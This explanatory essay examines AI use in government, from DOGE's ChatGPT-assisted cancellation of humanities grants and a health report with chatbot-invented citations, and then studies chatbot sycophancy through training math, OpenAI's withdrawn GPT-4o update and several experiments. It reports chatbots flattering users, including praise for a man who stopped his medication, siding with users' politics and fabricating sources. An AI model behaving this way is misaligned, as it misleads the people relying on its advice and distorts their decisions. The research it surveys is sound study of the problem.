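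The second was equal protection, which binds the federal government through the Fifth Amendment. McMahon found that in hundreds of cases, ChatGPT's only reason for a "Yes" was that the project concerned a particular race, sex or other protected group. The government had no adequate justification for ending grants on that basis. Congress had told NEH to support work on minority and tribal cultures, so DOGE was penalizing projects for a focus that the law favors.

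The third was authority, because Congress gave power over these grants to the chair of NEH and none to DOGE. The government maintained that McDonald had made the decisions, but McMahon pointed to McDonald's own email and to the lists Fox had drawn up.

The government also argued that any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing, and that Fox had used the tool only to bring out the "context" in which a grant might relate to DEI. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step." This could have been a good defense. Lawyers who search a company's emails often start with a loose filter and then read the results, and nobody blames them for the irrelevant emails it picks up.

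McMahon rejected the argument because she found no evidence of the second step. Neither Fox nor the government could name one grant where Fox had read ChatGPT's rationale, disagreed with it and let the grant continue. DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and chosen the criterion, and Fox defended several of the answers under oath. She wrote that classifications made by AI are "the Government's own for constitutional purposes" when the government adopts them.

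This part of the ruling matters well beyond the humanities because it means officials can't use the software as an excuse. But the ruling doesn't settle whether an agency acts arbitrarily by relying on a vague prompt. The plaintiffs also brought a claim under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make decisions, which lets courts strike down arbitrary decisions. McMahon left that claim undecided.

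McMahon permanently barred the government from enforcing the terminations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026). The order also forbids "giving any effect" to them, as quoted by the First Amendment Encyclopedia. The federal government has 60 days to appeal such a judgment. Ascher published his commentary on July 2, before that period ended, and mentions no appeal. If the government did appeal, a higher court could still reverse the trial court's decision.

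### A prompt that could have come out the other way

Fox could have written a prompt that gave the evidence a chance to point in either direction. For example:

> The full application and the reviewers' reports are attached. A project is a DEI program only if its main purpose is to train, hire or select people with regard to race or sex. Quote the passages that suggest this project fits the definition and those that suggest it does not. Then answer "fits," "does not fit" or "the documents do not settle it."

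This version replaces "at all" with a main purpose, defines the term, calls for both sides and allows the chatbot to be unsure. The whaling museum would almost certainly be classified as "does not fit," because one mention of an inclusive experience doesn't make diversity the purpose of a whale exhibit. The plastics study and the Colfax film would almost certainly be classified the same way. An agency might prefer a broader definition that includes the film. That would be a political choice, but everyone could see and dispute it.

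Fox could also have checked ChatGPT's answers without writing a new prompt, because NEH staff had already rated the grants. Where staff wrote "not applicable" and ChatGPT wrote "Yes," somebody should have read the file. Fox instead used these disagreements to find more grants to cancel.

A better-worded prompt would not have made the cancellations lawful. McMahon stressed that the accuracy of the DEI label did not matter, because the government may not end a grant over its viewpoint. DOGE would still have had no authority over the grants. A careful prompt also can't help if the people in charge disregard the answer, as they disregarded McDonald's statement that some of the rationales showed no link to DEI.

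Ascher notes that the blunt exchange with ChatGPT exposed the government's motive, and that courts very rarely see such direct evidence of discrimination. If Fox had asked for a balanced assessment of each project and then canceled the same grants, the files would have looked much more respectable, and the discrimination might have been harder to prove.

### The health report with missing studies

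Another well-known episode from the same spring left only the finished document, without the prompts and answers that survive in the grant case. In May 2025, the "Make America Healthy Again" commission, led by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on chronic disease in children. Reporters at the news site NOTUS found that seven of the studies it cited did not appear to exist. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, listed as an author of one of them, said she had not written it.

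Chatbots often invent studies with plausible titles and real researchers' names. More specifically, The Washington Post found that some web links in the references contained a tag that OpenAI's software attaches to its citations, which is strong evidence that someone used an OpenAI product to collect at least some of the references. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said the report had "formatting issues" that did not negate its substance, and referred questions about AI to Kennedy's department. The administration replaced the report with a corrected version.

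The Revolving Door Project treats the false references as AI-generated, and it is probably right. But the tag doesn't show whether a chatbot also wrote any of the argument, and the prompts are not public. A staff member may have asked an open question about children's health and received false sources along with real ones, or she may have asked for studies to support a finished paragraph. Only the second request would resemble Fox's, because the conclusion would have been written before she asked.

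It is also easier for an outsider to catch a citation to a nonexistent study than a wrong judgment that a grant "relates to DEI." Anyone can look for the study in a library catalog, but there is no similar reference for checking the judgment. The grantees needed a year of litigation to find out how DOGE had applied the phrase.

### Reasons for a decision already made

ChatGPT probably changed few of the decisions about the grants. On March 12, the day of the first meeting, Cavanaugh sent McDonald a list of 1,295 Biden-era grants. About $322 million of the money was unspent, and Cavanaugh wrote that it "can presumably be clawed back." McDonald understood the aim was to start with "a clean slate." Fox testified that he used the second review to find more grants to terminate.

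The fate of the grants without a DEI label supports the same conclusion. If DOGE put 1,477 grants on its lists and labeled 1,057 of them, it ended about 420 without the label. Only about 40 grants survived, so a "No" from ChatGPT could have saved at most that many. The West Texas veterans' project may have been one of them, since McMahon reports that DOGE did not mark it for termination.

Wolfson testified that the review began as a search for DEI and only later widened to anything that did not fit the administration's priorities, so the outcome was not necessarily fixed from the first day. Before the review widened, ChatGPT's answer may have mattered a good deal to a project that the staff had cleared.

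The chatbot also reduced the work of giving reasons. At ten minutes each, one person would need almost five working weeks to write the 1,162 explanations, and DOGE finished the whole exercise in about three. Without ChatGPT, Fox would have had to cancel fewer grants, find more staff or send McDonald a list with many explanations missing, which might have prompted more objections.

Supplying reasons in this way is different from persuading an official. The housing minister who asks what the evidence says about rent caps might change his mind if he got better advice. The acting chair of the agency gave Fox and Cavanaugh better advice, and they canceled the grants anyway.

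## Why chatbots agree with the person asking

Judge McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from Justin Fox's repeated requests that he wanted reasons to cancel grants. The court record can't settle this, but the suspicion is plausible. Training a language model to be a chatbot usually rewards answers that people like, and people tend to like agreement.

### How preference training works

After its first stage of training, a language model only continues text. Given a question about rent caps, it might add three more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training data. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard way to turn such a model into an assistant.

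The developer first trains the model on good sample answers. Next, the model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. The rater might see two replies to a man who thinks his town should ban gas heating, one short and warm, the other longer and full of caveats. From many such choices, the developer builds a rating model, a second program that gives every answer a score, *r*. The scores should predict the raters' choices through this formula:

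P(*a* beats *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that leads by one point wins 73 percent of the time, and one that leads by two points wins 88 percent.

Finally, the developer adjusts the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers more often, with a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as. The penalty is there because the scores are reliable only for answers like those the raters saw. If this stage works perfectly, the result is

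new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(*r*/β),

where ∝ means "proportional to" and β is the strength of the penalty. A large β keeps the chatbot close to the original model, and a small β lets the scores dominate.

Neither formula includes a term for truth, so truth affects the scores only if raters recognize a true answer and prefer it. A rater who has never read a study of gas heating may not recognize the true answer but can still tell which reply is friendlier.

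A slight preference among raters can have a large effect. Suppose raters choose between two otherwise equally good answers, one that agrees with the user and one that doesn't, and pick the agreeing one 60 percent of the time. The first formula then gives the agreeing answer a score ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 points higher. Suppose also that the original model gave each answer half the time and that β is 0.1. The second formula multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.405/0.1), or about 58, so the chatbot now agrees about 58 times for every time it doesn't.

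The exaggeration comes from β. If β were 1, the chatbot would agree 60 percent of the time, as often as the raters preferred agreement. When β is 0.1, training raises the raters' odds in favor of agreement, 1.5 to 1, to the tenth power, which gives odds of about 58 to 1.

The effect of training also depends on how often the original model agreed with the user. If it agreed only once in a thousand answers, the same training would bring it to about 5 percent. This is roughly the situation when a user insists that Paris is in Belgium. Training can shift answers toward the user much more on rent caps, because the model's data contain respectable arguments for both sides and the original model could easily have taken either one.

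In real training, developers combine several kinds of score and stop before the chatbot reaches the perfect result. Rafailov and colleagues' own method skips the rating model and adjusts the chatbot directly from the raters' choices. But its target is the same second formula, so it would pass on the same bias.

### When raters reward agreement

Preference training can also make a chatbot less sycophantic if the scores favor honest correction. The most common form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show that light training increases agreement with a user's false belief if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones, and decreases it if they score lower. Under heavier training, the few highest-scoring answers count for more and can reverse the result.

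The effect of training on agreement depends on how strongly raters prefer one answer to another, as well as which they usually prefer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that raters compare one agreeing answer with ten possible corrections. They prefer the agreeing answer to each of nine corrections 60 percent of the time, but the tenth correction is so clear that they choose it 99 percent of the time. Raters then pick agreement in a little more than half of all comparisons. But the corrections score slightly higher on average because the tenth is so far ahead, so training would reduce agreement.

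Shapira and colleagues also explain why raters with opposite politics don't solve the problem. Suppose half of the prompts come from people who support rent caps and half from people who oppose them, and raters slightly favor whichever answer sides with the person asking. The biases for and against rent caps cancel out, but the rating model can still learn from both halves that agreeing with the user scores well. A developer could therefore remove a left or right slant from its data and still produce a chatbot that agrees with users on both sides.

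Raters might favor agreement because it seems kinder or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared mistakes have the strongest effect when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, though they did not test this. This is how a chatbot's thumbs-up button works, since the minister who asks about his rent cap also rates the reply.

To see how often rating models give agreement a higher score, the researchers added a wrong belief to each of a set of factual questions, for example by having the user suggest a false answer and admit to being unsure. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available rating models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts.

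So the scores favored correction over agreement on most prompts, which is better than the stylized case might suggest. The researchers then had a chatbot write several answers to each prompt and kept only the highest-scoring one. Picking from more answers made the chosen answer more sycophantic on prompts where the scores favored agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. The chatbot was more sycophantic overall after full preference training than before it.

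These were trivia-style questions with correct answers that a rater could look up. Raters can't check whether a rent cap is a good idea in the same way, so they have less reason to prefer a policy answer that disagrees with the person asking. Chatbots may therefore agree with people more on policy questions than on trivia, but Shapira and colleagues did not measure this.

### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

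In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere gave models short biographies of fictional users, one of them a doctoral student in computer science at MIT, and found that the answers shifted toward what such a person would think. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* recounts that they linked this shift to preference training. According to Shapira and colleagues, a 2023 study by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for its truthfulness and other qualities.

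The problem became widely known in April 2025, when OpenAI changed GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The company finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, and users posted examples over the weekend. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects several. In one, a user said he had stopped his medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of him. Late on Sunday, OpenAI rewrote the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

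OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that added a new score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how ChatGPT used memory and recent data. Each change had looked good alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main score, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI also saw cases where stored memories of a user made the flattery worse, although it had no evidence that memory did so in general.

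OpenAI's tests failed for much the same reason as the training. The company had tried the update on a small group of users, who liked it, as people usually do when an adviser flatters them. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the users' reaction over the experts' unease.

This account comes from OpenAI. Georgetown Law notes that the company has published only summaries of its fixes and has not arranged for anyone outside to verify them. The account fits the mathematics, since adding a score that favors agreement should make a chatbot agree more.

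The speed of the change matters to governments as much as the flattery. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. An aide who asked ChatGPT about a bill on Wednesday and again on Saturday would have used two rather different versions of the model under the same name. GSA added ChatGPT to its catalog for federal agencies a little over three months after the update.

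### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues published the best-known recent measurement, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, in *Science* in March 2026. They tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and two Chinese developers, and report that the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did.

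The figure draws on three sets of prompts. The first contains 3,027 requests for general advice, where the models endorsed the user's past or planned actions 48 percent more often than human advisers did. The second contains 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts where the community had ruled against the writer, and the models took the writer's side in 51 percent of them. The third contains 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The models endorsed 47 percent of these.

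"48 percent more" is ambiguous, but it probably means 48 percentage points, because people endorsed the user's action in 39 percent of cases and the paper's chart labels each model with its difference from that number. That would put the models at about 87 percent, whereas a relative increase would put them at only 58 percent. The three results average 48.7, which may be where the headline figure comes from.

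The rates also leave out every answer that took no clear position. On the general advice questions, the typical model explicitly approved or disapproved in only 885 of its 3,027 answers. A chatbot that mostly offers neutral tips, but approves whenever it gives a verdict, would have a very high endorsement rate.

The human advice used for comparison came from popular Reddit replies and professional columnists, according to the 2025 preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues. People who write for an audience may be harsher than a friend or a civil servant would be. On the Reddit quarrels, the human rate is zero because the researchers selected the posts that way, so even a model that made random mistakes would look more lenient than people. Cheng and colleagues did get similar results when they used judgments from paid online workers instead.

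A more basic problem is that the audit used only one side's account of each quarrel, so it couldn't distinguish sycophancy from leniency. A sycophantic model that told the writer he was right would have told his sister the same about her version, whereas a lenient model would rate almost anybody's behavior as acceptable. Telling them apart requires asking the question again from the other side, as with the two ministers and the rent cap.

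The audit is relevant to government, even though nobody in it asked about policy, because it measured approval of people's plans, and an official might similarly write "I'm planning a 3 percent cap." It also suggests that market pressure won't solve the problem, because participants in the researchers' experiments rated sycophantic replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, and preference training relies on ratings like these. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better or worse.

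### Party labels and stated opinions

In August 2026, Fu and colleagues separately measured the effects of a user's political identity and stated opinion. Most earlier tests had looked at only one of the two.

They began with 450 policy questions on the economy, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. For every question, a model wrote a short, neutral news item with evidence for both sides. In one item, stricter air-quality rules had raised investment in new renewable energy projects by 22 percent and manufacturers' compliance costs by 12 percent. The chatbot had to comment on the item in at most 200 words.

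The researchers kept the news item the same and varied the information about the user. The baseline version included none. The second described the user's political type, one of nine that the Pew Research Center, a polling organization, uses to sort Americans from "Progressive Left" to "Faith and Flag Conservatives." The third instead included a heated first-person opinion on the news item, and the fourth included both. Three AI judges scored each of the chatbot's comments from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right), and the researchers measured how far the scores moved from the baseline.

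They ran this on 13 models: OpenAI's o4-mini and gpt-oss-120b, Google's Gemma 4, Meta's Llama 3.3, Amazon's Nova Lite, Microsoft's Phi-4, IBM's Granite 4.1, Mistral Small 3.2, and the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3, GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5 and MiMo-V2-Flash.

All 13 models shifted their answers toward the user's presumed politics when given only his political type and no stated view. On a 20-point scale, the gap between a model's answers to right-wing and left-wing users was 15.8 points for Kimi K2.5, 14.4 for GLM-4.7, 4.6 for Llama 3.3 and 4.0 for Mistral Small.

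Stated opinions also shifted most models' answers. Llama 3.3 shifted by 10.3 points between left-wing and right-wing opinions, Mistral Small by 8.3, and Qwen3 by only 1.1. Kimi K2.5, the model most sensitive to identity, shifted 5.2 points in the opposite direction, so a user who argued for the right got an answer further to the left. Across the 13 models, those that responded more to identity tended to respond less to opinion (rank correlation −0.76, where −1 would be a perfect reversal).

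Kimi's answers still depend on who is asking, even though its contrariness might look like independence. An adviser who always contradicts the minister is still basing his advice on the minister's views.

When given both the user's identity and opinion, the models shifted their answers by 3.8 to 7.1 points on average, which is less than the sum of the two separate shifts and close to the larger one alone. When identity and opinion conflicted, the answers sometimes moved toward the user's identity. For example, Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b moved almost 7 points to the right when a user described as a committed conservative argued for a left-wing policy.

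The judges also noted how each answer was slanted. The table shows the share of answers that treated one position as the only defensible one and the share that left out one side's facts or arguments.

| What the chatbot knew about the user | One defensible position | One side left out |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18% | 9% |
| Political type | 30% | 20% |
| Opinion | 38% | 28% |
| Both | 49% | 39% |

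The slant in the answers was easier to see when users stated an opinion than when the chatbot was given only their political type, though political type alone could change an answer a lot. An aide checking a reply for missing arguments would catch the slant more often if she had stated her view than if the chatbot had only been told whom she works for.

Deleting "greedy landlords" from the question would make the minister's prompt look neutral. But it would remove only one of the two signals if his title and party are in his signature or in the notes that the product keeps about him.

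The effects are large, but several features of the experiment may have enlarged them. The instructions told the chatbot that it was writing for a user with this background and asked for an opinion, which comes close to inviting it to tailor the comment. Asking it to assess the evidence might produce smaller shifts. The political descriptions were also much longer and more explicit than a typical email signature.

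The measurements are rough, too. The AI judges agreed fairly well about shifts caused by identity and less well when both signals were present. Human readers checked 100 of the answers with both signals, and their scores correlated only moderately with the judges' (0.63). A model wrote all the news items and opinions, which concern American politics. Most of the 13 models are open ones that anyone can download, and they don't include Claude or Gemini. Each test also stopped after a single answer. Fu and colleagues think longer conversations could produce stronger sycophancy, so their numbers may understate it in real use.

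### What the tests don't ask

*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* raises a different objection, that none of the studies it reviewed asked people whether they perceived the answers as flattering. Instead, the studies commonly measured sycophancy in five ways: giving the model a biography of the user, asking "Are you sure?", planting misleading words, pairing a picture with a false description, and having another model judge the answer. Because flattery is an attempt to please somebody, the paper recommends either measuring what users perceive or using a plainer term such as "agreeableness bias."

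Tests of whether chatbots agree with users mix up different faults. A chatbot may drop a correct answer after "Are you sure?" because it tends to agree with the user, or because it had low confidence in the answer from the start and would have dropped it after any challenge.

For policy advice, though, users' perceptions seem to matter less than the reviewers suggest. If a minister gets a favorable answer because he is a minister, the answer is less useful to him whether or not he feels flattered. Not feeling flattered may be worse, because he will then have no reason to discount the answer.

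How readers perceive a reply matters more in borderline cases. The review covers work up to 2024, before Cheng and colleagues ran their experiments with people. The researchers wanted a neutral reply for comparison but found that readers often took neutral replies as approval. A chatbot that lists the steps for introducing a rent cap without commenting on the idea may therefore leave the minister thinking it agrees with him, and a test that scores only the text would miss this.

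### What an endorsement is worth

If an adviser says yes to almost everything, her yes carries little information. Probability theory can show how little. All the numbers in this example are invented.

An official thinks a policy has a 60 percent chance of working, or odds of 1.5 to 1. She asks an adviser, who endorses it. To update her odds, she should multiply them by

P(endorsement if the policy works) / P(endorsement if it fails).

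An official believes a policy has a 60 percent chance of working. An independent adviser endorses 80 percent of the policies that work and 30 percent of those that fail, so its endorsement is 2.67 times as likely if the policy works. That endorsement raises the official's estimate to 80 percent. A sycophantic adviser endorses 95 percent of the policies that work and 80 percent of those that fail. Its endorsement is only 1.19 times as likely if the policy works, and it raises the estimate to 64 percent.

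| | Independent adviser | Sycophantic adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses a policy that works | 80% | 95% |
| Endorses a policy that fails | 30% | 80% |
| Endorses this official's policy | 60% | 89% |
| Chance that it works, after a yes | 80% | 64% |
| Chance that it works, after a no | 30% | 27% |

In the bottom row, an objection from the sycophantic adviser is worth slightly more than one from the independent adviser, because the sycophantic adviser so rarely objects. An official who knows that her chatbot tends to agree should largely ignore its praise and consider its objections carefully.

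The danger is greatest when the official counts repeated answers as independent advice. Suppose she asks the chatbot about a policy on Monday, rewords the question on Wednesday and asks again on Friday, and it endorses the policy each time. If she treats the answers as coming from three independent advisers, she multiplies her odds by 2.67 three times and becomes 97 percent sure. If the chatbot merely repeated itself, she should still be only 64 percent sure. Even three sycophantic advisers who had each assessed the policy afresh would justify only 72 percent.

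In practice, an official doesn't know these rates, and the published audits only partly supply them. Cheng and colleagues found that models sided with 51 percent of the people whom Reddit had judged to be in the wrong, which resembles the second row of the table. She would also need the first row, the rate at which a model sides with people who are in the right, because if it approved of 51 percent of both groups, its approval would be no evidence that she was right.

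### How a conversation drifts

The official in this example makes the ordinary mistake of counting one source three times. But in the simulation by Chandra and colleagues, even a user who reasons perfectly from what she believes about the chatbot can still become almost certain of something false. They built the simulation to explain why some people developed delusions after long chatbot conversations, but its structure also fits a policy question with two possible answers.

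The user's only error is to assume that the chatbot picks its facts impartially. The chatbot isn't given the true answer and isn't set up to convince her of anything in particular. A setting between 0 and 1 determines the share of replies it picks to please her, and the rest are impartial.

In the harsher version, the chatbot may also invent facts. If every reply is sycophantic, half of the simulated users become at least 99 percent sure of the false answer, and the other half become sure of the true one. The replies then contain no information about the world, and users become confident in whichever view they voiced first. Even if only one reply in ten is sycophantic, significantly more users reach that level of confidence in the false answer than with an impartial chatbot.

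To check whether invented facts alone could explain how many users were misled, Chandra and colleagues simulated a chatbot that made up facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It also misled some users, but significantly fewer, because its errors didn't build on one another.

A user who knows about sycophancy does better because she uses the replies to estimate how often the chatbot is flattering her. If the chatbot invents facts and flatters her most of the time, she soon notices and stops relying on it. A chatbot is more dangerous if it flatters her in less than about half of its replies, which is often enough to mislead her but too rarely for her to notice.

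A chatbot that selectively presented true facts misled these suspicious users more often than the one that invented facts, presumably because its answers were harder to tell from honest ones.

Real policymaking only partly meets the simulation's assumptions. The simulated chatbot draws new facts in every round, but research on rent caps is limited, so after twenty replies a minister would start to see the same studies again. If he noticed, his confidence would stop rising. Real officials also don't update their beliefs perfectly, which could make them either more stubborn or more gullible than the simulated user.

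The model probably underestimates how easily politicians are misled, because it assumes that the user voices each view as often as she believes it. When she has doubts, she argues the other side and hears facts that support it. A minister who has announced a rent cap defends it in every message, whatever he privately thinks. Suppose that the cap is a bad idea and that his chatbot always picks the more agreeable of two true facts. By the earlier arithmetic for the conversation loop, 64 percent of the facts he hears will be misleading, however doubtful he was at the start. If he begins undecided and believes the chatbot is impartial, he will be about 99 percent sure that the cap is a good idea after roughly 40 replies.

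By the same arithmetic, he could offset the chatbot's bias if he tossed a coin before each message and argued for the cap on heads and against it on tails. He would hear misleading facts 64 percent of the time in one role and 16 percent in the other, which averages to 40 percent, the same rate as with an impartial chatbot.

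## Experiments on whether agreeable advice distorts decisions

Real people don't reason as perfectly as the simulated users in Chandra and colleagues' work, so experiments are needed to test whether agreeable advice distorts their decisions. The experiments so far seem to conflict. In three research projects, people who interacted with an agreeable chatbot became surer of themselves. In a fourth, which covered a much wider range of decisions, an ordinary chatbot favored each person's side of the question but still brought people's choices closer together.

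Much of the conflict comes from what the researchers compared the chatbot with.

### Surer of being right

Cheng and colleagues found in an audit that models approve of people's actions far more often than other people do. They also ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four quarrels adapted from Reddit, where the community had ruled against the writer. Each read a single reply, which either approved of what they had done or said they were in the wrong. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half of the chatbots took the participant's side.

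Everyone then rated, on a seven-point scale, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologize or make amends. In the two experiments with imagined quarrels, people who got the approving reply rated themselves 2.0 and 1.5 points more in the right. In the live conversations about real conflicts, they rated themselves 1.0 point higher (about 5.2 versus 4.2). They were also less willing to make amends, by 1.45, 1.0 and 0.5 points respectively. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75 percent of those who had received a critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received an approving one.

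The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain their effect. Participants rated the flattering model 6 to 8 percent higher for competence and 6 to 9 percent higher for integrity, and were 13 percent more willing to use it again. Some called it "objective" or "fair" when it had only repeated their own view.

In one of the experiments, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the reply less if they believed it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. An official who sincerely distrusts chatbots may therefore still be influenced by them more than he thinks.

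These experiments compare an AI that approves with one that disapproves, because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval. This leaves a large gap, since we can't tell which of the two moved people. If the people in the live conversations would have rated themselves 5.2 without any chatbot, the flattery had no effect and the criticism caused the whole difference. The experiments also concern private quarrels, where the person asking has done something and wants to feel all right about it. A minister who asks about next year's rent cap may be more open-minded.

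*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people on topics closer to government. Hedrih (2026) describes them in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first, participants discussed gun control with GPT-4o. The chatbot was instructed to validate one group's views and challenge another's, and had no special instructions for a third. A control group chatted about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

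Short conversations with the validating chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and certain, while conversations with the challenging chatbot made them less so. People saw the validating chatbot as unbiased and the challenging one as highly biased. After being flattered, they thought more highly of their own intelligence and empathy.

The effect disappeared in the group without special instructions, which is the most relevant one for government because few officials tell their chatbot to flatter them. Conlon and Schwardmann, who summarize this research, note that standard models did not change people's attitudes on the four issues. The results were still an unreviewed preprint when Hedrih wrote about them in January 2026.

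### More confident and no closer to the answer

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, studied a task with a correct answer, so they could check whether people's confidence was justified. They used a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. The player sees 2-4-6 and has to work out the rule behind it. Most people guess something like "even numbers that go up by 2" and then test it with sequences that fit, such as 8-10-12. In this version the rule was that all three numbers are even, so every such test seems to confirm the wrong guess.

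Batista and Griffiths first show mathematically that an agreeable chatbot can mislead a player who reasons perfectly. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a player thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the rule is "even numbers that go up by 2" and a 20 percent chance that it is "any even numbers," which is the true rule. Suppose also that one in ten sequences of even numbers goes up by 2. She names the first rule 80 percent of the time and the second 20 percent of the time, and the chatbot replies with an example of whichever rule she named.

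If she names the wrong rule, she sees something like 8-10-12. She takes this for independent evidence, and her belief in the true rule falls from 20 percent to

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 2.4 percent.

If the player names the true rule, she will probably see something like 2-8-14, which rules out the other rule. Over many players, average confidence in the true rule stays at exactly 20 percent, so the group has learned nothing. But about 82 percent of the players are nearly certain of the wrong rule, and the other 18 percent are certain of the right one. An impartial chatbot would draw its example from the true rule whatever she said, and the example would settle the question nine times out of ten.

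The researchers then had 557 people play three rounds with GPT-5.1. In each round, players saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The system prompt determined how the chatbot picked the next sequence.

| How the chatbot picked sequences | Players who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
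| To contradict the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about this | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Players did about as badly with the chatbot that had no instructions as with the one instructed to confirm their guesses. Players who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often. They also lost most of their confidence, which was reasonable because most had started with a wrong guess and more than two-thirds never found the rule.

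In the random group, 16 percent of people left before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2 percent in the confirming group, probably because the random sequences were frustrating. These dropouts don't explain the result, since the random group's success rate is still about 25 percent if we count another 16 percent of the group as failures.

Every player got sequences from a chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have done without one. Wason found that people left to themselves mostly test sequences that fit their guess, so the ordinary chatbot may have given people the kind of sequences they would have tested anyway. It was clearly worse than an unbiased source of evidence, but it may not have been worse than no chatbot.

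The game is also abstract, and players were paid $1.10 for about five minutes. The chatbot could only suggest the next three numbers, whereas a chatbot asked about rent caps can point out a drawback the user has overlooked.

### With a chatbot and without one

Conlon and Schwardmann included people who had no chatbot. In March 2026, 1,510 American adults each made ten decisions from a set of thirty. The tasks included dividing $1,000 between savings and shares, choosing how much money to send to a stranger, and estimating a taxpayer's bill. Participants could earn a small bonus on most of them. The tasks came from earlier research by other economists, so Conlon and Schwardmann couldn't pick the ones most likely to give a striking result.

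After saying which way they leaned, people decided on their own in about a third of cases. In the rest, they first talked for about three minutes with an ordinary or a more sycophantic version of GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The versions differed only in one sentence of the system prompt, an instruction for the sycophantic chatbot to help people feel confident about their leaning and their reasons.

To measure sycophancy, the researchers listed 201 arguments that might come up and had another AI model mark which ones the chatbot raised. Research assistants who checked 160 of the conversations agreed with the model's markings 79 percent of the time and with one another 73 percent of the time.

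The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning, and 62 percent of the arguments it gave were on the user's side. But users who had leaned toward a higher number chose a lower one than similar people without a chatbot, and those who had leaned toward a lower number chose a higher one. Without a chatbot, the gap between the two groups was 1.03 standard deviations, where a standard deviation is the typical spread of choices among people who decided alone. The chatbot reduced that gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. On the earlier rent cap scale, the same reduction would leave supporters and opponents, who started 40 points apart, about 32 points apart.

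Two of the published conversations show how this can happen. In one task, three strangers each decide how much of $3 to put into a shared fund, which grows by a fifth before they divide it equally. Two participants leaned toward giving little. The ordinary chatbot explained to one that each dollar would return only 40 cents to the giver, but that everyone would end up with less if all three held back. It also suggested a moderate amount, and the participant gave $1.61. The sycophantic chatbot told the other to trust their instincts, and that participant gave nothing. The researchers selected these examples, so the conversations illustrate the result but don't add to the evidence for it.

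The conversations also reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations in the seven tasks with a correct answer. People became more certain too, by 0.14 in those tasks and 0.12 in the others.

Conlon and Schwardmann think the useful information in the chatbot's replies outweighed the flattery. People who lean one way have probably already thought of the arguments for that side, so one new objection can influence them more than three familiar points in favor. The researchers' data fit this explanation better than the alternatives they considered. More flattery moved people less far from their leaning, whereas it would have moved them further if they had seen through the flattery and rebelled against it. The slower tasks did not show a larger effect, which they should have if the conversation had only given people more time to think. People's answers also became more accurate, which would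 not have happened if the conversation had only confused them.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Three of the tasks allowed only yes or no answers, so someone who leaned toward yes could move only toward no, and any random change would bring the groups closer. When the researchers used people's certainty instead of their choice for these three tasks, the gap still narrowed, but by 0.13 instead of 0.22.

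Making the chatbot more sycophantic removed most of the benefit. The sycophantic version took the user's side in 77 percent of its arguments, and people who used it ended up about as far apart as people with no chatbot (the gap was 0.03 smaller, which could easily be due to chance). They were even more certain of their choices than users of the ordinary version in tasks without a correct answer. Their answers were no more accurate, and possibly less accurate, in tasks that had one.

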